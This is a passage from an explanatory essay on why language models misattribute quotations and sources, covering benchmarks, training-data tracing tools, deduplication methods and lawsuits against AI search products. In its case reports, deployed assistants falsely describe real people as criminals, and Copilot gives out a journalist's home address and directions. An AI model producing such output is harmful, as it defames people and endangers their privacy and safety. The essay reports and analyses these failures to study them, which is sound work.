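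*TruthfulQA*, the set of questions about misconceptions, covers some widely copied misattributions, including the line about war. But reported scores usually combine all 817 questions, most of which have nothing to do with authorship. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have learned the expected answers from discussions of the test. If so, a good score would show that the model had learned the corrections, but not how it handles misattributions that aren't in any benchmark.

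Models seem to repeat well-known misconceptions less often than people do. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025), four models accepted 8–24% of the myths when the question was neutral, while two groups of people in an earlier study accepted 51% and 63%. The models generally accepted more myths when the user seemed to believe them. The lower rates support Kalai and colleagues' point that further training reduces common misconceptions. Such training may not help with an obscure misattribution, which may have no widely available correction.

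Misquotations offer a similar test. In *The Empire Strikes Back*, Darth Vader tells Luke Skywalker, "No, I am your father", but many people remember the line as "Luke, I am your father." *Confidence Cartography* (Sanchez, 2026) measured how much probability Pythia models assign to the true and false versions of such shared false memories. The models tended to give the false version more probability, relative to the true one, when more people made the mistake in a YouGov survey. The rank correlation was 0.718 for the 1-billion-parameter model.

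That figure comes from only 13 items, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. (The project's page lists nine items in one place, but its published p-value fits 13.) The correlation also doesn't show that the models inherited the mistakes. A line that starts with "Luke" makes sense without the scene around it, which might make it easier both to remember and to predict. A better check would be to count both versions in the Pile, the open corpus used to train Pythia, and see whether the counts predict the models' preferences.

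### Finding mistakes in the training text

*HALoGEN* (2025) describes such a search for several kinds of error, but not for errors in references. The researchers took false statements from models and checked whether a training corpus contained the right fact, the wrong one, both or neither.

The results depended on the type of error. When models recommended software packages that don't exist, the corpora contained 38–72% of the names. When models described meetings between historical figures whose lives did not overlap, the corpora seldom mentioned both people in the same document. When models named the wrong college for a US senator, the corpus often contained the right one. Only OLMo's training data was public, so for the other models the researchers searched corpora that the developers might have used.

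Finding a name in the corpus doesn't prove that a model inherited an error. One of the false package names was "my_class", which programmers often use as a placeholder in their own code. The original text was correct, but the model used the name in the wrong context. The researchers also had no comparison group. If the corpora contained half of all plausible package names, including names that no model ever recommended, finding half of the false ones would be little evidence that models inherited them.

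The same problem would affect a search for misattributions. "Plato" appears near many remarks about war, so a search could easily find a page containing his name and the right words even if the model had only guessed the attribution.

### A test to separate the two causes

A better test would compare how often a model gives a copied error with how often it gives similar errors that nobody has made. If it gives the copied error much more often, it probably learned that error from its training text. The test needs a model such as OLMo or Pythia, whose training corpus is open, so that researchers can count how often each version appears.

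Inherited errors are easiest to tell from invented ones when they are misprints, because many possible misprints are about equally plausible. Suppose one misprint of a reference's page number has been widely copied, and 49 similar misprints never appear in the corpus. Researchers ask the model for the page number in many different wordings, without web search, and get 100 answers that each contain one of the 50 misprints. If the model were only guessing, each misprint would appear about twice. If the copied one appeared 30 times, about 28 of those answers would probably be inherited.

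Names are harder to compare because some are much more famous than others. A model might say "Plato" more often than "Xenophon" for any ancient-sounding line. One solution is to use pairs of sayings. Suppose websites wrongly credit one saying about war to Plato and another to the Chinese strategist Sun Tzu, and the corpus never links either saying to the other man. The results might look like this:

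| | Model says Plato | Model says Sun Tzu |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that websites credit to Plato | 50% | 5% |
| Saying that websites credit to Sun Tzu | 20% | 35% |

Plato's fame would make his name more common in both rows, so it can't explain why the model names him 30 percentage points more often for the first saying. The model names Sun Tzu 30 points less often for the first saying. The researchers would need many such pairs, preferably similar in length, subject and style.

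Style could still mislead researchers, since a model may name Plato because a saying sounds like him. One check is whether the difference is larger for errors with more copies in the corpus, as it should be if the model learned the error. Researchers could also choose an error that began to spread at a known date and compare a model trained on text from before that date with one trained on later text. Style could lead both models to name Plato, but only the later one could have learned the error.

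An exact search would miscount the copies, because it misses quotations with different punctuation and includes pages that mention the wrong name only to correct it. The researchers would have to read a sample of the pages to estimate how many make the mistake. They should also record how often each text appears with the right name, since that version competes with the error.

No one appears to have published a test of this kind. Topaz and colleagues started from known errors but did not count copies of those errors or compare them with similar errors that nobody had made. *HALoGEN* searched training text but did not include such a comparison either.

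Tay wrote in 2025 that he, too, had not seen a direct test of whether models learn human-made phantom references. He doubted that they often do. That is reasonable for a reference that appears in one or two papers, and the results of Topaz and colleagues support it. His doubt is less convincing for "The art of writing a scientific article", which has hundreds of citations, and it doesn't apply to popular misquotations, which may have thousands of copies.

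## Case reports from deployed systems and attempts to trace them

People sometimes sue when a chatbot or search engine describes them falsely, and their court papers can show which web pages the system was using. Most of these cases concern what someone did rather than what they wrote, but the errors resemble misattributions because they arise when a system merges two people or confuses a text's author with its subject.

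### Jeffery Battle

In 2023, Jeffery Battle, a US Air Force veteran living in Maryland, sued Microsoft because its search engine Bing described him as a convicted terrorist. As Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft* explains, Bing had combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Battle, one of the "Portland Seven", a group of US citizens who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The first names differ only in the order of two letters, so a program could easily treat one as a misspelling of the other.

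The error seems to have come from search. *AI and Your Business Libel Risks*, an article from the law firm BCLP, quotes Battle's complaint, which says that the summary linked to the Wikipedia page for Jeffrey Leon Battle and carried a notice that AI had generated it from "multiple online sources". The conviction was Jeffrey's, so the summary conflated the two men, probably while Bing was combining its sources. Bing could also have used a page that had already merged them, but nothing in the quoted passages suggests that it did.

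Battle had opened a Microsoft account in 2003, and the account's terms require arbitration for disputes over Bing and the chatbot Copilot. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) therefore ordered arbitration and put the lawsuit on hold, without deciding whether the summary was defamatory. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* (April 2025 or later), the docket did not show whether the arbitration had finished. Arbitration is usually private, so Microsoft's records of how Bing produced the summary may never become public.

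### Martin Bernklau

Martin Bernklau is a German journalist who reported on criminal trials. When someone asked Copilot who he was, it said he was a 54-year-old man who had confessed in court to abusing children. It also described him as an escaped psychiatric patient and a man who cheated widows. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* explains that these descriptions fitted defendants in trials he had covered. Copilot also gave his full address, his telephone number and, on request, directions to his home.

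In this case of role confusion, Copilot treated the reporter who wrote the articles as the person they were about. The articles were presumably correct, so Copilot introduced the error rather than copying it from them. A byline is easy to misread in this way once a program has reduced a page to plain text, because the reporter's name then appears next to an account of a crime, sometimes with only the word "By" to mark it as a byline.

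It is unclear whether the error came from training or from search. The accusations disappeared after a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, but Copilot produced them again a few days later. A filter that caught only some wordings or a change in the search results could explain this. heise online notes that giving Copilot the newspaper articles as sources would not fix the mistake, since it had misinterpreted those same articles.

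Bernklau also filed a criminal complaint, which failed because no real person counted as the statements' author. German courts have since taken a stricter view of company responsibility in other cases. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports on a decision that Google's AI summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams. Google is contesting the decision. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) reports that by October 2026, two German courts were treating AI answers as the platform's own speech.

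### Ashley MacIsaac and James Keene

In December 2025, organisers cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after reading online that he was a convicted sex offender. The Fader's *Musician says Google AI falsely accused him of sexual assault* (2026) reports that Google's AI Overview, the summary shown above its search results, had confused MacIsaac with another man with the same surname. The radio station CKOM reports that MacIsaac told reporters the claims came from online articles about a man elsewhere in Atlantic Canada. If so, the AI Overview conflated the two men during search, though their names matched less closely than in Battle's case, where the first names were also nearly the same.

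MacIsaac is suing Google for $1.5 million. The claim was still unproven when the National Post covered it in a story that also appears on the site Unpublished as *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup*. In an earlier statement, Google mentioned cases in which its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context", which also suggests that search was the cause.

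Google removed the error, but a search for the other man's offences then returned a warning that they had been wrongly linked to MacIsaac. The warning is accurate, but it puts his name beside the offences again. The experiments on negation neglect suggest that a later model trained on the warning could in principle learn the false link.

James Keene's suit against Google also alleges a false attribution. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the television series *Black Bird* tells his story. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarises his complaint, which alleges that in May 2025 an AI Overview cited Wikipedia for the claim that he was serving a life sentence without parole. According to the complaint, the Wikipedia article contained no such statement.

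*Black Bird* is about Keene's efforts to get a confession from Larry Hall, who is serving a life sentence. The system therefore most likely attributed Hall's sentence to Keene because the same pages discuss both men. This would be role confusion, as with Bernklau, followed by a misattribution to Wikipedia. A judge allowed part of the case to proceed in September 2026. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, alleging that the false statements had continued into late September. Google had not answered it as of 15 October.

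It is harder to establish from a complaint that a model invented a claim, because this requires showing that no source contained the claim and that it was not true of somebody else. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI made up accusations against him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed to get the case dismissed in July.

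### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

None of these cases is a clear example of an inherited error. The best-traced inherited error is a corrupted technical term, "vegetative electron microscopy". No such technique exists, though scanning electron microscopy does. The term shows how a mistake can pass from old documents into a model, although it isn't an attribution.

*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) suggests that the term "vegetative electron microscopy" arose twice. Two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews* were printed in columns, and the software that digitised them apparently read across the columns, joining "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the next. The phrase later appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through mistranslation, because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" look almost identical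 in writing. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

To find out which models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", the researchers gave each model passages from the original papers and checked how it continued them. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not, but the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did. From what they knew of each model's training data, the researchers concluded that the models most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl.

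The phrase suits such a test because a model would be unlikely to invent it. The evidence that the models learned the phrase from Common Crawl is weaker than the evidence that they learned it at all. GPT-3 was trained on filtered Common Crawl pages and GPT-2 was not, but GPT-3 was also more than a hundred times as large and could memorise more rare phrases. Continuing a passage from one of the scanned papers is easier than using the phrase unprompted, so the test doesn't show how often the models would put it into a new article.

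A scanning error and a translation error appear to have produced this phrase independently, so not every later use was copied from an earlier one. Some of the 22 papers may have got it from a language model, others from an earlier paper, and others from a new mistranslation.

### How often search assistants cite the wrong source

Lawsuits can't show how common such errors are, because people rarely sue over harmless ones. Two studies from 2025 tested search assistants on a fixed set of tasks. In the first, which Columbia Journalism Review's Tow Center published in March, researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and URL. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results, so the information was easy to find.

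The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 answers wrong. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. For Grok 3, 154 of 200 links led to error pages. Some tools credited a syndicated copy instead of the original article. Unlike an invented URL, the copy exists and has the right words, but another publisher ran them first. Paid versions of two tools answered more questions correctly than the free ones, but also gave more wrong answers because they declined less often.

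In the second study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested ordinary questions about the news. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of the answers and a serious sourcing problem in 31%.

Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, which accounts for much of the 31% overall. If each assistant gave about the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17%. The category includes missing and misleading sources as well as incorrect ones, so the 31% isn't a rate of misattribution. It also can't be compared with the Tow Center's 60%, because identifying an unlabelled excerpt is a different task from answering a question about the news.

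The companies have since replaced most of the tested models, so neither study shows how often current assistants make these mistakes. The problem had not disappeared by June 2026, when *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentioned a recent study in which AI Overviews regularly contained facts that their cited sources did not support.

### When search results repeat an error

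An assistant that searches the web can also accept a false attribution it finds there. In Tay's test, ChatGPT took a page citing Williamson's phantom article as proof that the article existed. As far as anyone knows, ChatGPT had not learned the false attribution in training.

Google Scholar creates citation-only entries from other papers' bibliographies. Tay points out that chatbots usually can't see these entries because the site blocks automated visitors. But the details still reach library catalogues, partly because some e-book and journal platforms turn each reference into a catalogue link. For a phantom reference, the link can open what looks like a normal catalogue record, with a button for requesting a copy. A chatbot or a student may mistake several such pages for independent confirmation when they all come from one bad reference.

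Language models may be especially poor at discounting such repetition. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables with conflicting details about a fictional person, place or other thing, and asked which detail was correct. They credited the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, named individuals or social media users. For each of 7,440 conflicts, they measured how far naming the sources changed the probability of an answer:

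$$\text{preference for } A = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named}).$$

Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution, government agencies and newspapers, to both kinds of individual. Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second.

Repeating a detail was enough to reverse the preference. When a government agency contradicted social media users, the models' preferences moved by these amounts on average:

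| Evidence for the social media version | Change in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the same table | 33.9 |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 |
| Two users, both named above a single table | 6.2 |

The models responded mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to how many people were behind it. Telling them to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Most models also seldom chose "can't be answered" when given the option, although the tables gave no way to tell which version was correct.

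The experiment gave the models short tables and made them choose without reasoning step by step. A current assistant that reasons at length and opens each page might notice that two pages are copies. The sources were also fictional, and Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that preferences for real ones may depend on the subject. Still, the result suggests that five scraped copies of a quotation page could outweigh one page by a Santayana scholar, even in a system that generally prefers scholarly sources.

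### Searching the training text

For a retrieved answer, the best evidence of where an error came from would be the list of pages the system fetched. For a parametric answer, researchers have to search the training text, which is possible only if the developer has published it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer from an OLMo model with all 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in the model's training data.

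The tool relies on infini-gram, a search engine for very large collections of text. Infini-gram stores a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there, so all copies of a phrase are next to each other in the list. A program can find them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions, and can count them from where the first and last copies fall in the list. In practice, the index is split into parts that the program searches at the same time.

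OLMoTrace then works as follows:

1. It finds the longest passages in the answer that match the training text word for word.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each passage and keeps the passages with the lowest results, which tend to be long or contain rare words. For an answer of 450 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each passage, choosing at random if there are more.
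4. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the question and answer, giving more weight to rare words.

The whole search takes about 4.5 seconds. In a test on 98 conversations, GPT-4o gave the top document an average relevance rating of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

A match proves that the words were in the training text, but Liu and colleagues warn that the matching documents didn't necessarily cause the answer and don't necessarily support it. A matching page might even be a correction of the claim in the answer.

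Attributions are also hard to trace because OLMoTrace's matches can't cross a full stop or a line break. If a quotation page puts the name on its own line, the tool can match the sentence, but not the sentence together with the name. A user would have to open the documents to see who is credited, and ten documents chosen at random from thousands would give only a rough idea of how often each person is. Searching infini-gram directly for "Plato said that only the dead have seen the end of war" would give an exact count, but only for that wording.

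Failing to find a match proves even less. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variables the researchers had renamed. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. In snippets of more than 15 tokens, the new names split the text into short pieces that appeared in many documents, and the true source no longer ranked first. Paraphrasing could similarly prevent an exact search from finding the source of a model's false attribution.

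### Estimating influence

Another approach asks which training documents affected the model most. Training on a document changes the model's weights in a certain direction, called the gradient. If training on an answer would change them in a similar direction, the document probably makes that answer more likely. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, estimate the influence of a document $d$ on an answer $a$ as

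$$I(d, a) = \bar{G}(d) \cdot \bar{G}(a),$$

where $\bar{G}$ is the gradient after several corrections, compressed to about 65,000 numbers and scaled to length 1. The result is close to 1 if the two directions are nearly the same and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers calculated this for an 8-billion-parameter model and every passage in C4, its 160-billion-token training corpus.

"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" compares its method, TrackStar, with BM25, a standard keyword search. For each of about 5,400 facts, the researchers took the ten passages each method ranked highest and checked whether any of them stated the fact. They then trained the finished model on each passage for one more step to see how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

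| | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar found changed the model more. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even those known to state the fact raised the probability less than TrackStar's choices did (0.52 points versus 0.90). So the passage that states an attribution may not be the one that most influences a model's answer.

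The comparison's design partly favours TrackStar, because TrackStar measures the similarity of gradients, and one training step changes the answer's probability roughly in proportion to that similarity. A step at the end of training can also miss a document's original effect, because if the model learned a common fact early on, another passage about it may change very little.

Some of the influential passages would look irrelevant to a human reader. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the most influential passage was about Alemayehu Mariam, a political scientist in California. The model may have guessed the city from the first name. A model could also credit a text to the right author through a similar guess.

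Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 questions the model had answered incorrectly, which bears on whether a model picks up errors from its training data or makes them up. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the ten most influential passages supported the model's answer. But many of these answers were not really wrong. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor and the answer key listed him as a comedian, but he is both. Most of the remaining influential passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests the model was guessing.

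This is some of the best evidence that ordinary factual errors are mostly invented, though the inherited share could be higher than 28.5%. TrackStar found a supporting passage for only about half of the facts in the main test, so it may have missed many passages that contained the wrong answer. BM25 would have been better for that search. The program that judged whether a passage supported an answer also misjudged 11–13% of a checked sample. The questions covered general facts, for which widely copied errors may be less common than for famous quotations.

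### Finding a source that researchers planted

Nobody knows which document in real training data a model learned a fact from, so it is hard to tell whether a tracing tool has found the right one. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) avoided this problem by writing 3,537 articles about invented people, places and events. They trained nine models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and rewritten versions of them. They then asked the models questions and tested whether tracing methods could find the article behind each answer.

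They also added decoys, which kept an article's subject and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed to answer the questions. A method that only looks for similar text will tend to choose the decoys. The researchers trained their own method to distinguish the right article from the decoys, using examples in which the right article was known.

On average, the best existing search methods put the right article among their top ten for 37.3% of answers, and the new method did so for 52.2%. The figures were 55.7% and 77.2% for plain questions, but 12.0% and 17.7% for questions that approached the subject indirectly. The new method therefore helps most when the question already contains good clues.

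A real corpus has billions of documents and no known answers to learn from, so the method would probably do much worse there. Li and colleagues also say that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer, but doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. For a misattribution on the web, such a tool could at best produce a short list of pages for someone to read.

### Removing documents and training again

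The most direct way to test whether certain documents caused an answer is to remove them and repeat the training. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, did this for short stretches of the training of two OLMo models. They found facts a model had just learned, such as which country a town is in, and went back to the previous saved version of the model. They then replaced the documents that mentioned both the town and the country with unrelated ones and repeated that stretch of training.

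The models learned fewer of the facts, which shows that the removed documents had contributed. But accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either name. Results for other facts hardly changed in either case.

The models may have learned the rest from documents in earlier stretches, which the researchers had left in place, or by combining several documents that each contained part of the fact. A trace that lists only pages with both names would miss these causes. Identical training runs also gave slightly different results, so the researchers ran each version five times. If they had compared only one run with the suspect pages and one without, they could have mistaken this variation for the pages' effect.

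The same experiment could test whether pages that credit the line about war to Plato caused a model to do so. It would have to cover all of training, since the line could appear at any point. If the experimenters removed only the pages with both the line and his name, the model might still guess Plato. Removing every page that mentions Plato would prevent this, but it would also remove nearly everything the model could learn about ancient philosophy, so the result would be weak evidence about the effect of the quotation pages.

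## Deduplication: what removing copies corrects and what it misses

Corpus builders routinely remove duplicate documents, mainly to save computing time and to make models less likely to recite their training text. Removing duplicates also changes how often a text appears with each name credited for it, so it can weaken or strengthen a copied misattribution, depending on which version people copied and how.

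### Finding the copies

The simplest method is exact hashing. A program computes a short number, or hash, from each document. Identical documents get the same hash, so the program can find copies by sorting the hashes. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a later generation of the OLMo models, reports that this step cut 38.7 billion web documents to 12.8 billion. But changing one character changes the hash, so this method misses a copy with a new byline.

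MinHash finds documents that are nearly identical. The program breaks each document into overlapping sequences of, say, five words. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of sequences in two documents, their similarity is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Billions of documents have too many pairs to compare directly, so the program hashes every sequence and keeps only the smallest hash for each document. The smallest hash in the two documents combined is equally likely to come from any of their sequences, so both documents have the same minimum with probability $J$. The program repeats this with many hash functions and divides the minima into $r$ buckets of $b$ each. It treats two documents as duplicates if they agree on a whole bucket, which happens with probability

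$$1 - (1 - J^b)^r.$$

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 14 buckets of 8 hashes each to deduplicate FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. This setting catches 92% of document pairs with a similarity of 0.8, 56% of those at 0.7 and 5% of those at 0.5. The program then chains the matches into clusters, as some record linkage programs do.

Corpus builders set different similarity thresholds for treating documents as duplicates. *The Pile* (2021) uses about 0.5, *Olmo 3* uses 0.8, and *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) uses 0.9. The Olmo developers also computed the actual similarities within each cluster to undo false matches.

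Another method uses a sorted index like infini-gram's to find repeated passages and removes them from documents that otherwise differ. The Olmo developers removed repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, or about 80 English words.

Embedding-based methods compare documents by meaning. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes one called SemDeDup, which uses a small language model to turn each document into a list of numbers called an embedding. It then groups the embeddings into clusters and removes documents that are too close to another in the same cluster. According to *CuraWeb* (2026), a typical cutoff is a cosine similarity of 0.95, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Such a method can catch paraphrases, but it might also treat two long pages as duplicates when one credits a line to Plato and the other credits it to Santayana, because one name may hardly change the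 embedding.

### The 2021 experiment

Much of this practice follows Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021). *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* found one 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times in C4, even though C4's builders had already removed repeated paragraphs. About 3% of C4's documents were near-duplicates, and 7% of its tokens were in repeated passages of at least 50 tokens. In RealNews, a corpus of news articles, the figures were 14% and 19%.

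"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" compares models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on C4 and on two deduplicated versions of it. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The model trained for one pass on the original corpus copied 1.9% of its generated tokens from its training text, in passages of at least 50 tokens. Removing near-duplicate documents reduced this to 0.2%, and removing repeated passages reduced it to 0.1%. The models trained on deduplicated text predicted other text about as well as the model trained on the original corpus, and sometimes better.

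These figures measure how much a model recites its training text, not whether it attributes quotations correctly. The line about war and Plato's name together take up only about ten tokens, so a model could repeat the misattribution in every answer without changing the figures.

### Three hundred copies of two pages

Suppose 300 pages name the wrong author for a poem, but all of them are copies of two originals. Another 40 pages, written independently, name the right author. The wrong name appears on 300 of the 340 pages, or 88%. If deduplication keeps one copy of each original, the wrong name appears on 2 of 42, or about 5%. A model that learns from frequencies would then favour the right author.

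However, the program has no information about who wrote the poem. If the 300 copies named the right author and the 40 independent pages named the wrong one, the same procedure would raise the wrong name's share from 12% to 95%. This could happen to the line about war if many sites reprinted one scholar's correction while bloggers kept crediting Plato in their own words.

The result also depends on how much of the corpus the program compares at once. Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb from 96 Common Crawl snapshots and deduplicated each one separately. Suppose each snapshot has a 30% chance of including any given page. A page without copies would appear in about 29 snapshots, but at least one of the 150 copies of each wrong original would appear in practically all 96. The corpus would then contain 192 documents with the wrong name and about 1,152 with the right one, so the wrong name's share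 would be 14% instead of 5%.

### Three hundred quotation lists

Now suppose the 300 pages are lists of quotations, each with a different selection in a different order, and any two of them share only the line about war and Plato's name. No two pages are identical, so exact hashing removes nothing. A list of 1,000 words has 996 sequences of five words, and two such lists share six of them. Their similarity is

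$$J = \frac{6}{996 + 996 - 6} \approx 0.003,$$

far below any threshold in use. Even two lists that shared half their quotations would have a similarity of only about 0.33, and FineWeb's settings would match them about once in 500 comparisons. The shared text is also much too short for a threshold of 50 tokens or 500 bytes. All 300 pages survive, and Plato keeps 88% of the statements. An embedding-based method might remove some of the lists because they are all about war, but that would depend on their other quotations.

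A corpus can still contain a lot of repeated text after its near-duplicate documents are removed. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed near-duplicate documents from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, and split the rest into pieces of about a sentence. By length, 57% of the remaining text was in pieces that occurred more than once.

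Their own method counts how often each piece occurs in the whole corpus and decides how many copies to keep. For a piece of $L$ characters (fewer than 512) that occurs $C$ times, the number is

$$T = \left\lceil 1 + (g - 1)\left(1 - \frac{L}{512}\right) \right\rceil, \qquad g = C \times 0.97^{\,C-1},$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a passage of 200 characters, this keeps 4 copies out of 5 but only 1 out of 300. A passage with the right name could therefore end up with more copies than one with the wrong name, even if it started with far fewer.

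This wouldn't help with the quotation lists. To avoid breaking up documents, the program leaves in any run of repeated text shorter than 100 characters. The line about war has 39, so it would normally stay on all 300 pages.

More aggressive removal can separate a quotation from its attribution. Penedo and colleagues tried keeping only one randomly chosen copy of each line in the corpus. On lists that print names on their own lines, this could leave the quotation on one page and "Plato" on another. They also tried removing only duplicate lines of at least ten words, which would have kept every copy of the nine-word line about war. Both versions produced worse models than deduplicating each snapshot separately.

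Lee and colleagues warned of a similar problem with longer passages. Suppose the Courier prints the same 90-word biography of Maria Lopez under all her articles. A program that removes repeated passages would keep the articles but delete most of the biographies, so a model could learn what she wrote without learning that she wrote it. It is unclear whether any copy would remain in the Olmo corpus. According to the main text of *Olmo 3*, the program kept at least one occurrence of each repeated passage, but the appendix describes removing every occurrence.

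Rewritten copies are even harder to find. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as models become more capable, documents with the same meaning but different wording affect their training in increasingly similar ways. MinHash treats 300 paraphrases of one mistaken article as separate documents, but they may therefore influence a large model much as 300 exact copies would.

### Which copy survives

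Deduplication programs usually keep one copy from each cluster of near-duplicates and delete the others. Penedo and colleagues chose the copy at random. The Olmo developers kept the most recently crawled version, as did the Japanese corpus and *WanJuan-CC* (2024). Wang and colleagues kept copies of repeated passages in order of document number. None of these rules depends on whose name is on the page.

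Keeping the newest version helps when a site corrects a byline, because the correction replaces the mistake. But scraped copies are always newer than the article they copy, and the original may have disappeared by the latest crawl.

Suppose Lopez's story about the bridge has 150 near-identical versions. Of these, 90 credit Lopez, 30 credit nobody and 30 credit the scraping site's operator. Before deduplication, Lopez is credited three times as often as the operator. If the program keeps one version at random, that version has a 20% chance of crediting the operator and a 20% chance of crediting nobody. The program also deletes the other 149 versions, which were evidence of who wrote the story.

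Lee and colleagues found a real pair of this kind in a collection of news sentences. The two versions of a story were identical except that one began with the place, "MINEOLA, N.Y.", and the other with "(AP)", for the Associated Press. Keeping only the first would remove the credit to the news agency.

It matters less which copy is kept when the copies are exact, because they have the same text, including any byline. But their URLs differ. If the kept copy came from a site that scraped the text, a developer who later uses URLs to identify publishers may credit that site instead of the original publisher.

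### Why some builders put copies back

Removing more duplicates doesn't always produce a better model. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest. This deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots, and a model trained on the result was hardly better than one trained without deduplication. To find out why, they trained one model on the text they had kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text they had removed from it, after deduplicating the removed text separately. The removed text produced the better model. The kept text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, presumably because good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later crawls.

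Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found a similar effect with models of 7 billion parameters. They selected 138 billion tokens from a larger corpus in several ways:

| Selection | Average score on 22 tests | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Random documents after removing all duplicates | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Random clusters, with all their copies | 34.1 | 25.1 |
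| One copy of each document that had at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |

Training on many copies of the same documents was clearly harmful. But selecting documents at random worked better without first removing all duplicates, because documents with many copies were more likely to be selected, and those documents were better on average.

Some builders therefore record how many copies each document had and use that number to decide how often to repeat it. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes an earlier scheme that used a document 3 times if it had 2 to 5 copies, 8 times if it had 101 to 1,000, and 10 times if it had more. In the first example, the two wrong originals had 150 copies each, so each would appear 8 times. The wrong name would then appear in 16 statements alongside 40 with the right name, or 29% of the total instead of 5%.

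The number of copies is poor evidence that an attribution is correct, though it may be reasonable evidence of good writing. People share a line about war because they like it, and seeing Plato's name on it may make them like it more.

None of these experiments measured whether models named authors more accurately after deduplication, and Lee and colleagues state that they did not investigate the negative consequences of deduplication. The closest results come from Wang and colleagues, who trained models on several versions of FineWeb-Edu and tested them on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. The model scored 27.7% when they removed only near-duplicate documents, 24.3% when they also removed all but one copy of each repeated piece of text, and 28.1% with their own method. The lowest score may have occurred because short repeated pieces contain facts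 that a model learns only through repetition. But Wang and colleagues report only one score for each version, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

A test on attribution would need three groups of sayings: some with the wrong name on copied pages, some with the wrong name on differently arranged lists, and some with the right name on copied pages. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the original corpus and another on the deduplicated corpus, then ask both who said each saying. If the arithmetic above is right, deduplication should raise accuracy for the first group, leave it about the same for the second and lower it for the third.

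### Counting witnesses instead of pages

A better measure of support for an attribution would be the number of people who got the name independently of one another. In the example of the lists, 300 pages credit Plato, but perhaps only a few of their authors got the name from something other than another list.

Counting witnesses would require several steps:

1. Find every statement that links the text to a name, and set aside those that deny the link.
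2. Group different wordings of the text and different spellings of the name.
3. Estimate which pages took the name from which others.
4. Adjust the training data to match.

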